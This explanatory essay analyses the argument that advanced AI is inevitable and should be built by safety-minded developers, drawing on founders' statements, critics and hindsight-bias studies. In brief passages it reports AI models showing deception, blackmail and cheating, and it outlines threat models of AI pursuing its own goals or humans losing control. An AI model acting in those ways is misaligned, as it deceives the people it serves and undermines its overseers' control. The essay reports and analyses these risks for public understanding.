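# The argument that advanced AI is inevitable and should be built first by careful developers, and its critics

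## What does the inevitability argument say?

The inevitability argument is a justification for building a technology that its builders think could be disastrous. Its proponents argue that advanced AI is coming no matter what any one person or company does, because the rewards are too large for everybody to leave it alone. They also think that how it turns out depends a good deal on who builds it. They conclude that people who take the danger seriously should build it first, rather than leave it to people who don't. The founders of several leading AI companies have reasoned this way. Some critics reply that the belief in inevitability is itself a large part of what drives the race.

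In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace described two options for someone who fears that a machine will seize control of the world. They can try to build another machine that seizes control first and spares humanity, or they can try to stop anyone from building such machines, at least while nobody knows how dangerous they are. The inevitability argument favors building, and it rests mostly on the claim that prevention is hopeless.

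### Advanced AI and why some people fear it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Definitions of AGI vary. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or surpasses human-level intelligence across a range of tasks, while *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires it to equal the most competent humans in every cognitive field. A forecast that AGI is certain by some date can easily be right under the looser definition but wrong under the stricter one. A frontier developer is a company building the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

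Part of the fear comes from how these companies make their systems. Engineers train a model on huge amounts of text and on practice tasks, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule, and then find out how it behaves. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the process to growing something and lists deception, blackmail and cheating among the behaviours that have appeared. Alignment is the problem of getting such a system to act as its designers or users intend. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio worries about entities that are smarter than humans and pursue their own goals, when nobody has a reliable way to make those goals compatible with humanity's.

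Catastrophe could also happen without AI disobeying anyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad, describe several ways. A government could use an obedient AGI to dominate everyone else, or attack a rival to keep it from getting one. Repeated, rapid disruptions could weaken societies until they collapse. People could also gradually hand over decisions to AI systems until they have lost control altogether. Someone can accept the inevitability argument without thinking any of this is likely. Amodei, for example, rejects the argument from first principles that AI takeover is probable, and thinks the odds are good if people act decisively.

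### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone will build advanced AI.
2. If one developer abstained, that would barely change when advanced AI arrives.
3. The outcome depends on who builds it and how.
4. A careful developer at the front makes the outcome better.
5. Therefore careful people should build it, and fast enough to lead.

The conclusion needs all four. If premise 1 is false, a person who fears advanced AI has an obvious alternative to building it, which is to help make sure that nobody does. A newcomer to the online forum LessWrong, Amy, in *Why is AGI/ASI Inevitable?*, asked exactly this: can't people just decide not to? Several replies granted that in theory they can. The trouble, according to these replies, is that a refusal works only if every actor who could and would build the thing either holds back or runs into someone able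 to stop it, whereas building takes only one. Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, answers that "every actor" is at present a very short list, and counts just two companies at the frontier, both in the same city. (That count leaves out Google DeepMind.)

Premise 2 is about when AGI will be built. Suppose somebody is certain to build AGI eventually, but one leading company's withdrawal would set the whole field back ten years. Withdrawing would then give safety researchers ten more years, and premise 1, though true, would be no reason to forgo them. Amodei claims that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast". He also claims that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would carry on. Evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the other, because a company with several close rivals is much easier to replace than a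 country that is home to most of those rivals.

Premise 3 fails if advanced AI is safe no matter who builds it, or lethal no matter who builds it, because in either case it makes little difference who gets there first. In the lethal case, a careful developer who got there first would be the one to cause the disaster. Borretti presses this second possibility by asking what people who work on making AI go well would do if there were no way for it to go well. The argument therefore assumes that advanced AI is dangerous enough to need care, but not so dangerous that care can't help.

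Even if the builder's identity matters, premise 4 could still be false, because a careful developer might have to stop being careful to stay ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assume that racing always involves some willingness to trade safety for speed. Amodei's reply is that if export controls on chips hold the autocracies back by a few years, the democracies can use that buffer to build more carefully and still win comfortably. Whether the buffer is used that way depends on how companies behave under pressure, which premise 3 does not address.

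Premises 2 and 4 also trade off against each other, which the bare list hides. Suppose a careful company's entry brings AGI forward by *m* months, counting any extra hurry it provokes in its rivals, and each lost month of preparation raises the chance of catastrophe by *c* percentage points. Suppose too that the company has a probability *q* of ending up in the lead, and that having it there lowers the chance of catastrophe by *g* points. On these very simplified terms, entering helps only if

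*q* × *g* > *m* × *c*

With a 30 percent chance of leading and a 10-point benefit, the left side comes to 3 points. If entry loses six months, each worth half a point, the right side is also 3 points and the company has done no net good. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show how much the argument depends on the word "barely" in premise 2. Even a modest chance of doing some good is enough when *m* is close to zero, but with a larger *m* the developer has to be both very careful and quite likely to lead.

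A national version of the argument looks similar but rests on self-interest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, reconstruct their opponents' view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had raced. In their example, a country whose rival races gets 2 points for racing and 0 for holding back. If the rival holds back, the country gets 4 points for racing and 3 for holding back. Two racing countries therefore get 2 points each when they could have had 3. If this is right, each country has a self-interested reason to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that to say a country *morally* should race, one has to add that its victory would be much better for the world, which amounts to applying premises 3 and 4 to states.

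Different evidence bears on different steps:

| Step | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Premise 1 | Why does a technology look inevitable once it exists? Did anyone predict today's AI before it arrived? Would it have arrived anyway? Can a society refuse or slow a valuable technology? |
| Premise 2 | How much did AI's path depend on particular people, decisions and money? Would it have arrived anyway? |
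| Premises 3 and 4 | Does a careful developer at the front lower the risk? |
| The step to 5 | Does "someone else will build it" justify building it? Were earlier technology races real, and is this one? |

### Five strengths of "inevitable"

Premise 1 has no date in it, and no description of how the thing gets built. People who call advanced AI inevitable may mean any of the following:

- Somebody will build it at some point, if science carries on.
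- Somebody will build it this century.
- Somebody will build it this decade.
- Somebody will build it by the present technical route, which is to train large neural networks with ever more computing power.
- Somebody will build it under the present degree of competition, with a few companies and two countries pressing one another for speed.

Anyone who believes AGI will arrive this decade must also believe it will arrive this century. The claims about route and competition are separate from these claims about timing. AGI could arrive this decade from a single government project with no close rival, or by the present route after a fifty-year pause.

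The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, gave the "at some point" claim a careful form, which he called the Technological Completion Conjecture. The conjecture is that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. Funding decisions can still change which capabilities come sooner. Bostrom also thought technology could be central to history even if, in a re-run, the Industrial Revolution might have come at another time and place, or not at all. In a shorter chapter with the same title, also from 2009, he asked people who doubt such technologies whether they doubt their feasibility or only that they will arrive within fifty, two hundred or ten thousand years, and people who are sure the technologies will arrive can be asked about timescales too.

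The argument depends heavily on long time horizons. If the chance that somebody builds AGI were a steady 2 percent a year, the cumulative chance would be about 18 percent over a decade, 87 percent over a century and nearly 100 percent over a millennium. Refusing permanently would mean pushing the yearly chance down towards zero and holding it there, which is much harder than delaying AGI.

Borretti objects that people discussing inevitability shift from the far future to the present without anyone noticing. He proposes the term "n-inevitable", meaning inevitable within *n* years. His example is "I'm going to die someday, so why not today?", where everyone accepts the premise but the conclusion plainly doesn't follow. Similarly, the claim that somebody will eventually build AGI gives a company no reason to hurry to train its next model. To justify hurrying, the company needs something like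 the third and fifth claims together, that AGI is coming soon and that rivals are close behind. It probably needs the fourth as well, since a lead in today's methods is worth little if AGI comes from different ones.

Technological determinism could support the stronger claims. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) defines its strong form as the view that technology develops by its own internal logic and dictates social change, and objects that this fails across much of human history. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind and wrote a thesis on determinism, offered a more moderate position in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. In his account, technology only makes new options possible, and military and economic competition pushes people to take them, because a group that declines a useful technology eventually loses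 ground to one that adopts it. He also thinks that AI breakthroughs can't come before computing is cheap enough and are unlikely to come much later, since by then any PhD student can afford the experiment. This argument supports inevitability within a span of years but leaves open who makes the breakthrough.

Competition is awkward evidence for inevitability because it depends partly on what the competitors believe. Fisher and Severini trace the argument to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who declared a technological "singularity" inevitable in 1983 and added a decade later that the desire for competitive advantage would help bring it about. They conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. A defender of the argument can accept this without changing their view, since a mistaken belief can still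 lead a rival to race.

### Reasoning from the past

Disputes about these claims rely heavily on history. An outcome is contingent if it depended on events or choices that could easily have gone otherwise. A counterfactual is what would have happened if a given decision or event had been different. It can't be observed, but historians can sometimes estimate it. For example, Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union to its first atomic bomb in 1949. Bostrom, relying on the historian David Holloway, writes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that without them the bomb would have come within another year or two. On that estimate, espionage made only a modest difference to the date, so the existence of a Soviet bomb was not contingent on it.

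An event has retrospective predictability if it seems foreseeable after it happens, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it. The phrase comes from the opening of Nassim Nicholas Taleb's *The Black Swan* (2007), which MacTutor's *Prologue to The Black Swan* reproduces. Taleb applied it to rare, momentous events that nothing in the past convincingly pointed to, but that people find explanations for afterward.

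People use AI's past as evidence about its future. If the last ten years of progress seem almost inevitable, people may naturally suppose that the next ten are fixed too. Amodei describes a smooth rise in capability with a "decade-long track record", while granting that it may not continue, and says that powerful AI was probably inevitable once humanity invented the transistor. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a critical reading of company texts, finds a clearer example in a 2024 essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which goes from melted sand to computer chips to AI in a single sentence. The paper argues that this account makes AI look like the next stage of a very old process and obscures the firms and investors who made particular choices.

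Some patterns in the record are not products of hindsight. Dafoe points to scaling laws, the measured relationships between the computing power used to train a model and the model's performance, which seem to let researchers predict results years ahead. A forecast written down beforehand is much better evidence than a curve drawn through the successes afterwards. But even a perfect scaling law only relates performance to computing power, and can't predict whether anyone will keep paying for that computing power.

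## Who has used the argument, and in what words?

### From an email to a company

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote. If it was going to happen anyway, he added, it seemed good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" and thought many of the top 50 or so researchers would join. He suggested that the technology belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit, while the staff would get startup-like pay if it worked. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation." The exchange became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which the two men later founded with others, and the full text is in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk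 and OpenAI*.

Altman gave no reason for thinking AI was unstoppable and no date for its arrival, so his claim is "inevitable" only in the weakest sense, that somebody will build it at some point. He also didn't state premise 2, that one developer's abstaining would barely change the date. He came closest with the word "anyway", which implies that AI would arrive whatever he and Musk did, and which Musk's lawyers left out when they quoted the email in their *First Amended Complaint* (2024). But their work could still make AI arrive sooner, and Altman didn't ask how much sooner.

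The two men had apparently tried restraint first. According to the complaint, Musk tried and failed to stop Google from buying the AI lab DeepMind, then hosted dinners about how to counter Google. He also took his worries to President Obama in 2015. In early March of that year, Musk's lawyers wrote, Altman asked him to help draft an open letter urging the US government to regulate AI. The complaint is partisan and was written to show that Altman "feigned altruism" to get Musk's money. If its chronology is right, though, less than three months passed between the plan for a letter and the conclusion that nobody could stop AI, which was little time to test restraint. Altman's email still promised to support regulation "aggressively", so he seems to have thought that governments could shape AI but not prevent it.

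The founders said much more about premise 3, that the outcome depends on who builds AI, and they worried about concentrated power at least as much as about carelessness. A month after the first email, Altman proposed a lab that would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", because distributing the technology widely seemed safest. An email in OpenAI's archive of the period shows that by November he was planning bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety.

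Their testimony in the 2026 trial fits this. Musk told the jury that Google's co-founder Larry Page had not cared enough about AI safety and had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI, as Gold, Delouya and Maruf reported in *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* (2026). Musk wanted an open-source nonprofit as a counterpoint to a closed, profit-making company. According to Fortune (2026), he testified that he and Altman had plotted to keep AI away "from the bad guys". Altman testified that nobody should have sole control of AGI, however good their intentions, as Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). Both men were litigants recalling their motives after eleven years, so their accounts deserve some suspicion, but the 2015 emails support them fairly well.

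The same reasoning soon caused trouble inside OpenAI. In September 2017 two co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to Musk about the terms he wanted for a new company. They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", but pointed out that Musk's terms could give him absolute control of AGI, which they had founded OpenAI to avoid.

The founders also privately doubted whether they could win. Altman testified that he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google seemed so far ahead, according to Gold and Delouya's *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (2026). By 2018 Musk thought the attempt to compete was nearly futile. WTOP News' *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026) quotes his warning to the others that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough.

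These doubts weaken premise 4, since a careful developer can't do much good at the front if it never gets there. However, they make premise 2 easier to believe, because a lab with no hope of catching Google was unlikely to make Google move faster. But a newcomer strong enough to take the lead could also push the leader to speed up, so in the inequality *q* × *g* > *m* × *c*, a company's chance of leading, *q*, and the number of months by which it brings advanced AI forward, *m*, will tend to rise together.

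After OpenAI reached the front of the field, people who distrusted it founded competitors. Seven of its former leaders formed Anthropic, and Musk launched xAI in 2023. AP's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that the judge in Musk's lawsuit told the lawyers that Musk, "despite these risks", was building a company in exactly the same field. Premise 3 gives anyone who thinks the current leader is the wrong sort of developer a reason to start another company.

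Musk now thinks the plan backfired. In July 2026 he told the editor of *The Economist* that backing OpenAI had sped up the race, and he cited Anthropic's split from OpenAI and later success as evidence, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). He is hardly a neutral witness, since he competes with both companies and had just lost his case against OpenAI because the jury found that he had sued too late. He also didn't estimate how much faster the race had become. But he was describing his own mistake, which rivalry doesn't explain as easily.

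By 2019 Altman had become blunter and dropped the "almost" he had used in 2015. In an interview that year, which the *New York Times* reporter Cade Metz described in a 2023 profile, he paraphrased J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs: "Technology happens because it is possible." Taken literally, this means a technology will be developed if it is possible. That is a stronger claim than Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture, which also requires scientific and technological effort to continue. Altman's claim also seems inconsistent with his own career, since he had spent four years recruiting people and raising money to make one technology happen. He could answer that he only meant somebody would do it, but then he is restating premise 1, still without a date or a supporting argument.

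### Anthropic's bet

Anthropic's early public statement of its reasoning, *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), is much more careful, because it makes a claim about the technical approach of the time and gives a time frame and evidence. It says that AI might have an effect comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps starting within the decade. As evidence, it cites the predictable improvement of models as developers trained them with more computing power.

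Anthropic's case for building is also more specific. It argued that large models behave in ways that small ones don't, so safety researchers need access to models near the frontier, and an institution that cares about safety therefore has to be able to work with them. This gives premise 4 a mechanism, which Altman's email lacked. (Anthropic later added another, a "race to the top" in which rivals copy its safety practices.) The company also acknowledged the problem with premise 2, that safety-motivated work could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and said it had to avoid this, but it didn't estimate the size of the problem.

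*Core Views* also has a passage that doesn't fit the inevitability argument. Anthropic considered a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe. It would then gather the evidence and sound the alarm, so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. A company that expects institutions could do this, even as a last resort, can't believe premise 1 in its strongest form.

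By 2026 Anthropic was stating the argument more briefly. In the constitution that sets out the character and values it wants its Claude models to have, the company called its position peculiar because it is developing a technology that it thinks could be among the most dangerous in history. It described this as "a calculated bet", reasoning that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

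Here "regardless" combines premises 1 and 2, but the "if" makes both conditional. Anthropic states what follows if AI is inevitable but gives no reason in this passage to believe that it is. It is candid in calling its decision a calculated bet, but it published no estimate of the odds. Elsewhere in the constitution, it conceded that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably be developing AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. On that view, the present degree of competition, the fifth sense of "inevitable", is a regrettable fact about our society rather than an unavoidable result of technology.

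### Amodei's essay of January 2026

Amodei went further than his company's constitution. He called the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". Near the end of the essay, he imagined a species on each of thousands of worlds learning to use tools, getting through industrialization and nuclear weapons, and then learning to turn sand into machines that think. He thinks humanity's survival of that last test will depend on its character and determination. So he treats powerful AI as certain to arrive but its outcome as still open, which combines premises 1 and 3.

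Amodei's reason for premise 1 is that the recipe is simple. Given suitable data and enough computing power, he wrote, powerful AI comes close to appearing by itself. That is why he thinks its creation was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", or arguably since people first controlled fire. A simple recipe is hard to keep secret and easy to stumble on, which supports the claim that somebody will eventually build powerful AI, but it barely helps predict when. Counting from the control of fire gives a range of hundreds of thousands of years. Even someone who accepted the claim about the transistor in 1947, when engineers at Bell Labs built the first one, would not have known whether to expect powerful AI in 1980 or 2080.

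Amodei has separate, better evidence that powerful AI could arrive soon. He thinks it could be one or two years away, and no more than a few if the exponential trend continues. He cites the scaling laws, which he and his co-founders were among the first to document, and Anthropic's use of AI to write much of its code, which speeds up building the next system. He also says progress could be much slower than he imagines. But the trend lasts only while companies keep paying for it, so it is almost no evidence about whether they could stop.

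Amodei addressed premise 2 in one sentence, saying that others would get there "nearly as fast". He did not compare the leading companies or estimate how long it would take to replace one, so "nearly" could mean three months or three years. The simplicity of the recipe supports his claim a little, since a rival who already knows it needs only money, chips and staff. But a leading company's withdrawal might affect these too, if investors became worried or the company's researchers went elsewhere.

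Amodei did argue for the national version. He argued that if the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, because the economic and military value is enormous and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce an agreement. Both reasons are sensible, and they support the claim that those countries would continue. But premise 2 also needs them to build powerful AI at about the same time as the democracies would have, and a footnote on chip exports makes that look doubtful. Amodei writes there that China is determined to build its own chip industry and that this will take it "many years". If so, democracies that stopped and also withheld their chips might delay powerful AI by years. Amodei would presumably reply that an autocracy would then get there first, and that this would be worse than powerful AI arriving early. That may well be right, but it is an argument from premise 3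 about which countries should win, and it doesn't show that stopping would leave the date unchanged.

Amodei's proposal contains the same tension. He called it "fundamentally untenable" to stop AI or even slow it substantially, then recommended export controls to slow the autocracies by a few years. The two positions are compatible if one group of countries can slow another but nobody can slow everyone. Yet a government that can keep chips from foreign buyers could also limit how its own companies use them. The obstacle at home is political, as he acknowledges. With trillions of dollars a year at stake, he writes, US policymakers have largely rejected even modest measures. His use of "inevitable" therefore includes a political forecast, which may be accurate now but could change after an election or an accident. He allowed that much more significant action might eventually be warranted, and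 he later wrote essays on pacing, the deliberate slowing of capability growth.

Amodei warned against believing that doom is inevitable, which he called "a false and self-fulfilling belief". He didn't consider whether believing that AI is inevitable might be self-fulfilling too, as Fisher and Severini argue it is. The two cases may differ, because despair might stop the few people working on safety, whereas the money would attract builders whether or not anyone believed AI was inevitable. But he would need to argue for that claim about how people respond to incentives and beliefs.

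The table sets each statement against the premises and the senses of "inevitable".

| Statement | Premises | Sense of "inevitable" | Support offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's email, 2015 | 1 and 3 | At some point | None for premise 1 |
| Altman's paraphrase of Oppenheimer, 2019 | 1 | At some point | None |
| Anthropic's *Core Views*, 2023 | 3 and 4 | Perhaps this decade, by the present route | Past gains from scaling; the need to study large models |
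| Claude's constitution, 2026 | 1 and 2 as an "if"; 3 and 4 | No date | None for 1 and 2 |
| Amodei on the transistor | 1 | At some point | The simplicity of the recipe |
| Amodei on the next few years | 1, with a date | This decade, by the present route | Scaling laws; AI's help with its own development |
| Amodei on rival companies | 2 | Under present competition | None |
| Amodei on authoritarian countries | 1 and 2, for countries | Under present competition | Incentives; no means of enforcement |

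Premise 2, which links "AI is coming" to "so we may as well build it", has the weakest support, and nobody cited here tried to measure it. The strongest evidence is for continued progress along the present route, and the builders' own spending helps produce that progress.

### A story that serves its tellers

The AI Now Institute, a research organization that studies the industry's power, argued in 2025 that talk of AGI puts a "veneer of inevitability" over choices that companies and governments are making. The reasoning is that if one company doesn't achieve AGI, another will. The institute thinks this gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the harms of existing systems, as though government had no part in the race. Meanwhile the US government, under both Biden and Trump, used investment, executive authority and regulatory inaction to push American companies ahead.

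Developers need continuous spending on chips and data centers, and the AI Now Institute argued that the promise of a breakthrough always just over the horizon keeps investors' money coming. It compared this with the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on AI, partly out of military hopes and partly out of fear of Japan. The program did not meet its own goals. The comparison gives fair reason to be wary of dated predictions and of appeals to foreign rivalry to win funding. It is much less damaging to a prediction with no date, which no failure could refute, since a believer can say that the planners were right about AI but thirty years early.

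The AI Now Institute was equally critical of people who fear AI. It argued that those most vocal about existential risk have sped up the industry as much as anyone, because warnings about an all-powerful technology also advertise it. Its example is OpenAI's launch announcement of December 2015, in which the founders wrote that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society or how much it could damage it. Musk's later regrets lend the institute's claim some support.

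The part of the institute's case that relied on doubts about the technology itself now looks weak. The institute cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, and scholars who held that large models can only recombine what people have already made. In November 2026, as the progressive news site Common Dreams reported, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, after working on it with the company's Claude. Hype alone no longer plausibly explains why companies say powerful AI is coming. The institute's points about government and investors still hold, because companies can profit from a prediction even if it is true.

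The defenders' best reply to criticism of their motives is that having a motive to believe something doesn't make it false. An umbrella seller who forecasts rain may be right. But the motive does make the forecast less informative. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a listener starts out at 50 percent on some claim of inevitability, and that company founders would assert it 90 percent of the time if it were true and 80 percent of the time if it were false. Hearing a founder assert it should then move the listener only to about 53 percent. Self-interest is a reason to discount the testimony and look for other evidence, but not to think the claim less likely than before.

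The documents also don't suggest that the belief was simply a pose. Altman wrote his email in private, years before there was a product to sell, though he was writing to a rich man whose backing he wanted. In their 2017 email, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions, and that this was why they had not pushed harder on who would control AGI, even though they feared an AGI dictatorship. Amodei's motives are harder to judge. He has argued for regulating his own industry, which seems to go against his own interest, but he also reports that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in a year of speaking out, and the chip controls he favors would hold back its Chinese competitors.

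Some critics of inevitability work in the industry. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, warned that humanity could lose control of AI that improves itself and called for the whole industry to depart from the "default path". In Common Dreams' paraphrase, he also urged companies to stop taking superintelligence for granted, as if all that remained to decide was how to build it safely. But the site also quotes him as saying "Superintelligence is arriving." He may have meant that it will arrive unless companies change course, but someone who heard only that sentence would come away believing premise 1.

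Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with the main point of Wang's post but pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or stop, or that governments should make it do so. Fithian proposed that companies immediately stop training new frontier models and that governments negotiate an international deal with China. He added that this would mean taking power away from industry leaders.

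## Why does a technology look inevitable once it exists?

When Amodei writes that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor, he is judging a past whose outcome he already knows. Once people know that something happened, they tend to think it was more likely than they would have thought beforehand. Psychologists call this hindsight bias and have measured it in experiments for fifty years. The bias gives everyone a reason to distrust the feeling that AI had to come, and the experiments give some idea of how much to distrust it.

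### The British, the Gurkhas and four endings

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiments on hindsight in 1975, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. In one, 100 students in Jerusalem read a short passage about a war they probably didn't know, which began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage included facts in favor of each side. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely on ground that suited their raids. The British commanders were used to fighting on the plains, and most of them suffered minor defeats in the mountains.

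Fischhoff divided the students into five groups of 20. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four also read a final sentence that stated one of four possible outcomes as fact, so three of these groups read something false. He then asked everyone how likely each outcome had been, based on the passage.

| Outcome | Average estimate, students told no outcome | Average estimate, students told this outcome had happened |
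|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The right-hand column adds up to about 171 percent. Only one of the outcomes could happen, so these groups can't all have been right about how likely "their" ending had been.

The students also gave more weight to facts that fit the outcome they believed had occurred. In a Hebrew-language version, they rated each fact's importance on a seven-point scale. Students who believed the British had won gave 5.78 to the fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney's complaint that historians make the existing order look inevitable by "dragging into prominence the forces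 which have triumphed". His students did this within half an hour, even when the victory was fictional.

Fischhoff repeated the experiment with a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, telling people an outcome raised their estimate of its likelihood. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds. But the bias very seldom made an outcome look certain, since only about 2 percent of the students who had learned an outcome gave it a probability of 100 percent.

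Asking people to ignore an outcome they knew only slightly reduced its effect on their estimates. When Fischhoff asked new students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, the gap between their estimates and those of students who hadn't been told it shrank from 10.8 percentage points to 9.2. When he asked others to guess how students who hadn't been told had answered, the gap was 8.7 points. The results were uneven, and for the Gurkha war the effect almost disappeared. Students who tried to ignore a British victory gave it a 29.8 percent chance, compared with 29.4 percent from students who hadn't been told of one. Fischhoff could see no reason for this except sampling error.

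### How large the effect is, and whether warnings help

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, a typical person who knows the outcome rates it as more likely than about 65 percent of people who don't know it do. An earlier analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), found a correlation of 0.17 and called it small. That is equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations, which is close to the 2004 figure. The 2004 analysis also found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events and case histories. AI's history is a real event, so the average probably slightly overstates the effect there.

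Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's record for *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and an effect of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran the same experiment on 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between foresight and hindsight, with a pooled effect of only 0.12. The bias itself is hard to doubt because so many other studies support it, but the evidence doesn't justify using a single effect size for every event and audience.

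Warning people about hindsight bias seems to do almost nothing to reduce it. In a 1977 experiment described in *I knew it all along*, Fischhoff told participants about the bias and instructed them to avoid it, but they still showed it. His retrospective on the field, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warnings have no discernible effect. Reading about the bias here is therefore unlikely to protect readers from it.

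Explaining how outcomes that didn't happen could have happened may reduce hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, recommend this method, called "consider the opposite". In one study they describe, physicians who had to give a reason for each competing diagnosis showed less bias about the correct one, though some bias remained. Two or three alternatives are enough. People who try to think of ten find it hard, and then take the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were never plausible. In a meta-analysis, Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce the bias did not show smaller effects, but they pooled every kind of attempt, which could hide one method that works. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias*, wrote that some later methods have succeeded, but that researchers typically have to go to great lengths for a sizable reduction.

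### Remembering, explaining and claiming foresight

"I knew it all along" can express three beliefs, and Roese and Vohs separate them:

- *Memory distortion* is misremembering one's own forecast ("I said it would happen").
- *Inevitability* is believing that events could not have gone otherwise ("It had to happen").
- *Foreseeability* is believing that one could have predicted the outcome oneself ("I knew it would happen").

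A researcher needs the original forecast to detect memory distortion. In early 1972 Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict what would come of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, including whether he would meet Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their predictions. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to things they believed had happened, and lower ones to things that hadn't.

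A discussion of AI on an online forum shows why written records matter when people say they foresaw something. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* describes its writer's feeling that they could have foreseen how ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, would wake the public up to AI, and asks whether this was hindsight bias. A commenter replied that some of what the post described had long been a default scenario of theirs, and cited publications from 2015 and 2018. The commenter also had "a distinct memory" of making a related point in online comments, but couldn't remember on which site. The memory may be accurate, but other people can check only the publications.

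Inevitability is the part of hindsight bias that matters most to the argument for building AI, because it is a belief about the world rather than about anyone's ability to predict. It also depends most on explanation. According to Roese and Vohs, the bias is greater when people have a better explanation for what happened, and a surprising outcome increases it only if they find an explanation that resolves the surprise. They draw on the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that people looking ahead readily see that many causes could lead to many outcomes. When they look back, they start from the one outcome that occurred, trace the causes that led to it, and overlook the other possibilities.

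People can believe that an outcome was inevitable without believing that they foresaw it. Someone may honestly say that they never expected a machine to write a decent essay, but that it was bound to happen given cheap computing. This person claims no foresight and misremembers nothing, yet may still overestimate how fixed the outcome was. Believers in inevitability can therefore make this mistake even if they are modest about their own predictions. Roese and Vohs caution, however, that the evidence for treating these beliefs as separate components of hindsight bias is still thin.

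### Taleb and the story fitted afterwards

Taleb uses the phrase "retrospective predictability" for the way events seem foreseeable once they have happened, and it applies to inventions too. In the prologue to *The Black Swan*, he invites readers to list the inventions that have appeared since they were born, compare them with what people had expected, and count how many came on schedule.

Experimenters measure hindsight bias by comparing people's judgments with and without knowledge of the answer. Taleb's phrase instead describes how an event looks before and after it happens. He thinks storytelling produces much of the difference. People can hardly look at a sequence of facts without linking them as causes and effects, a habit he calls the narrative fallacy. Facts that fit the story are easier to remember than facts that led nowhere, so people gradually forget the latter, and the event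 seems easier to explain with each retelling.

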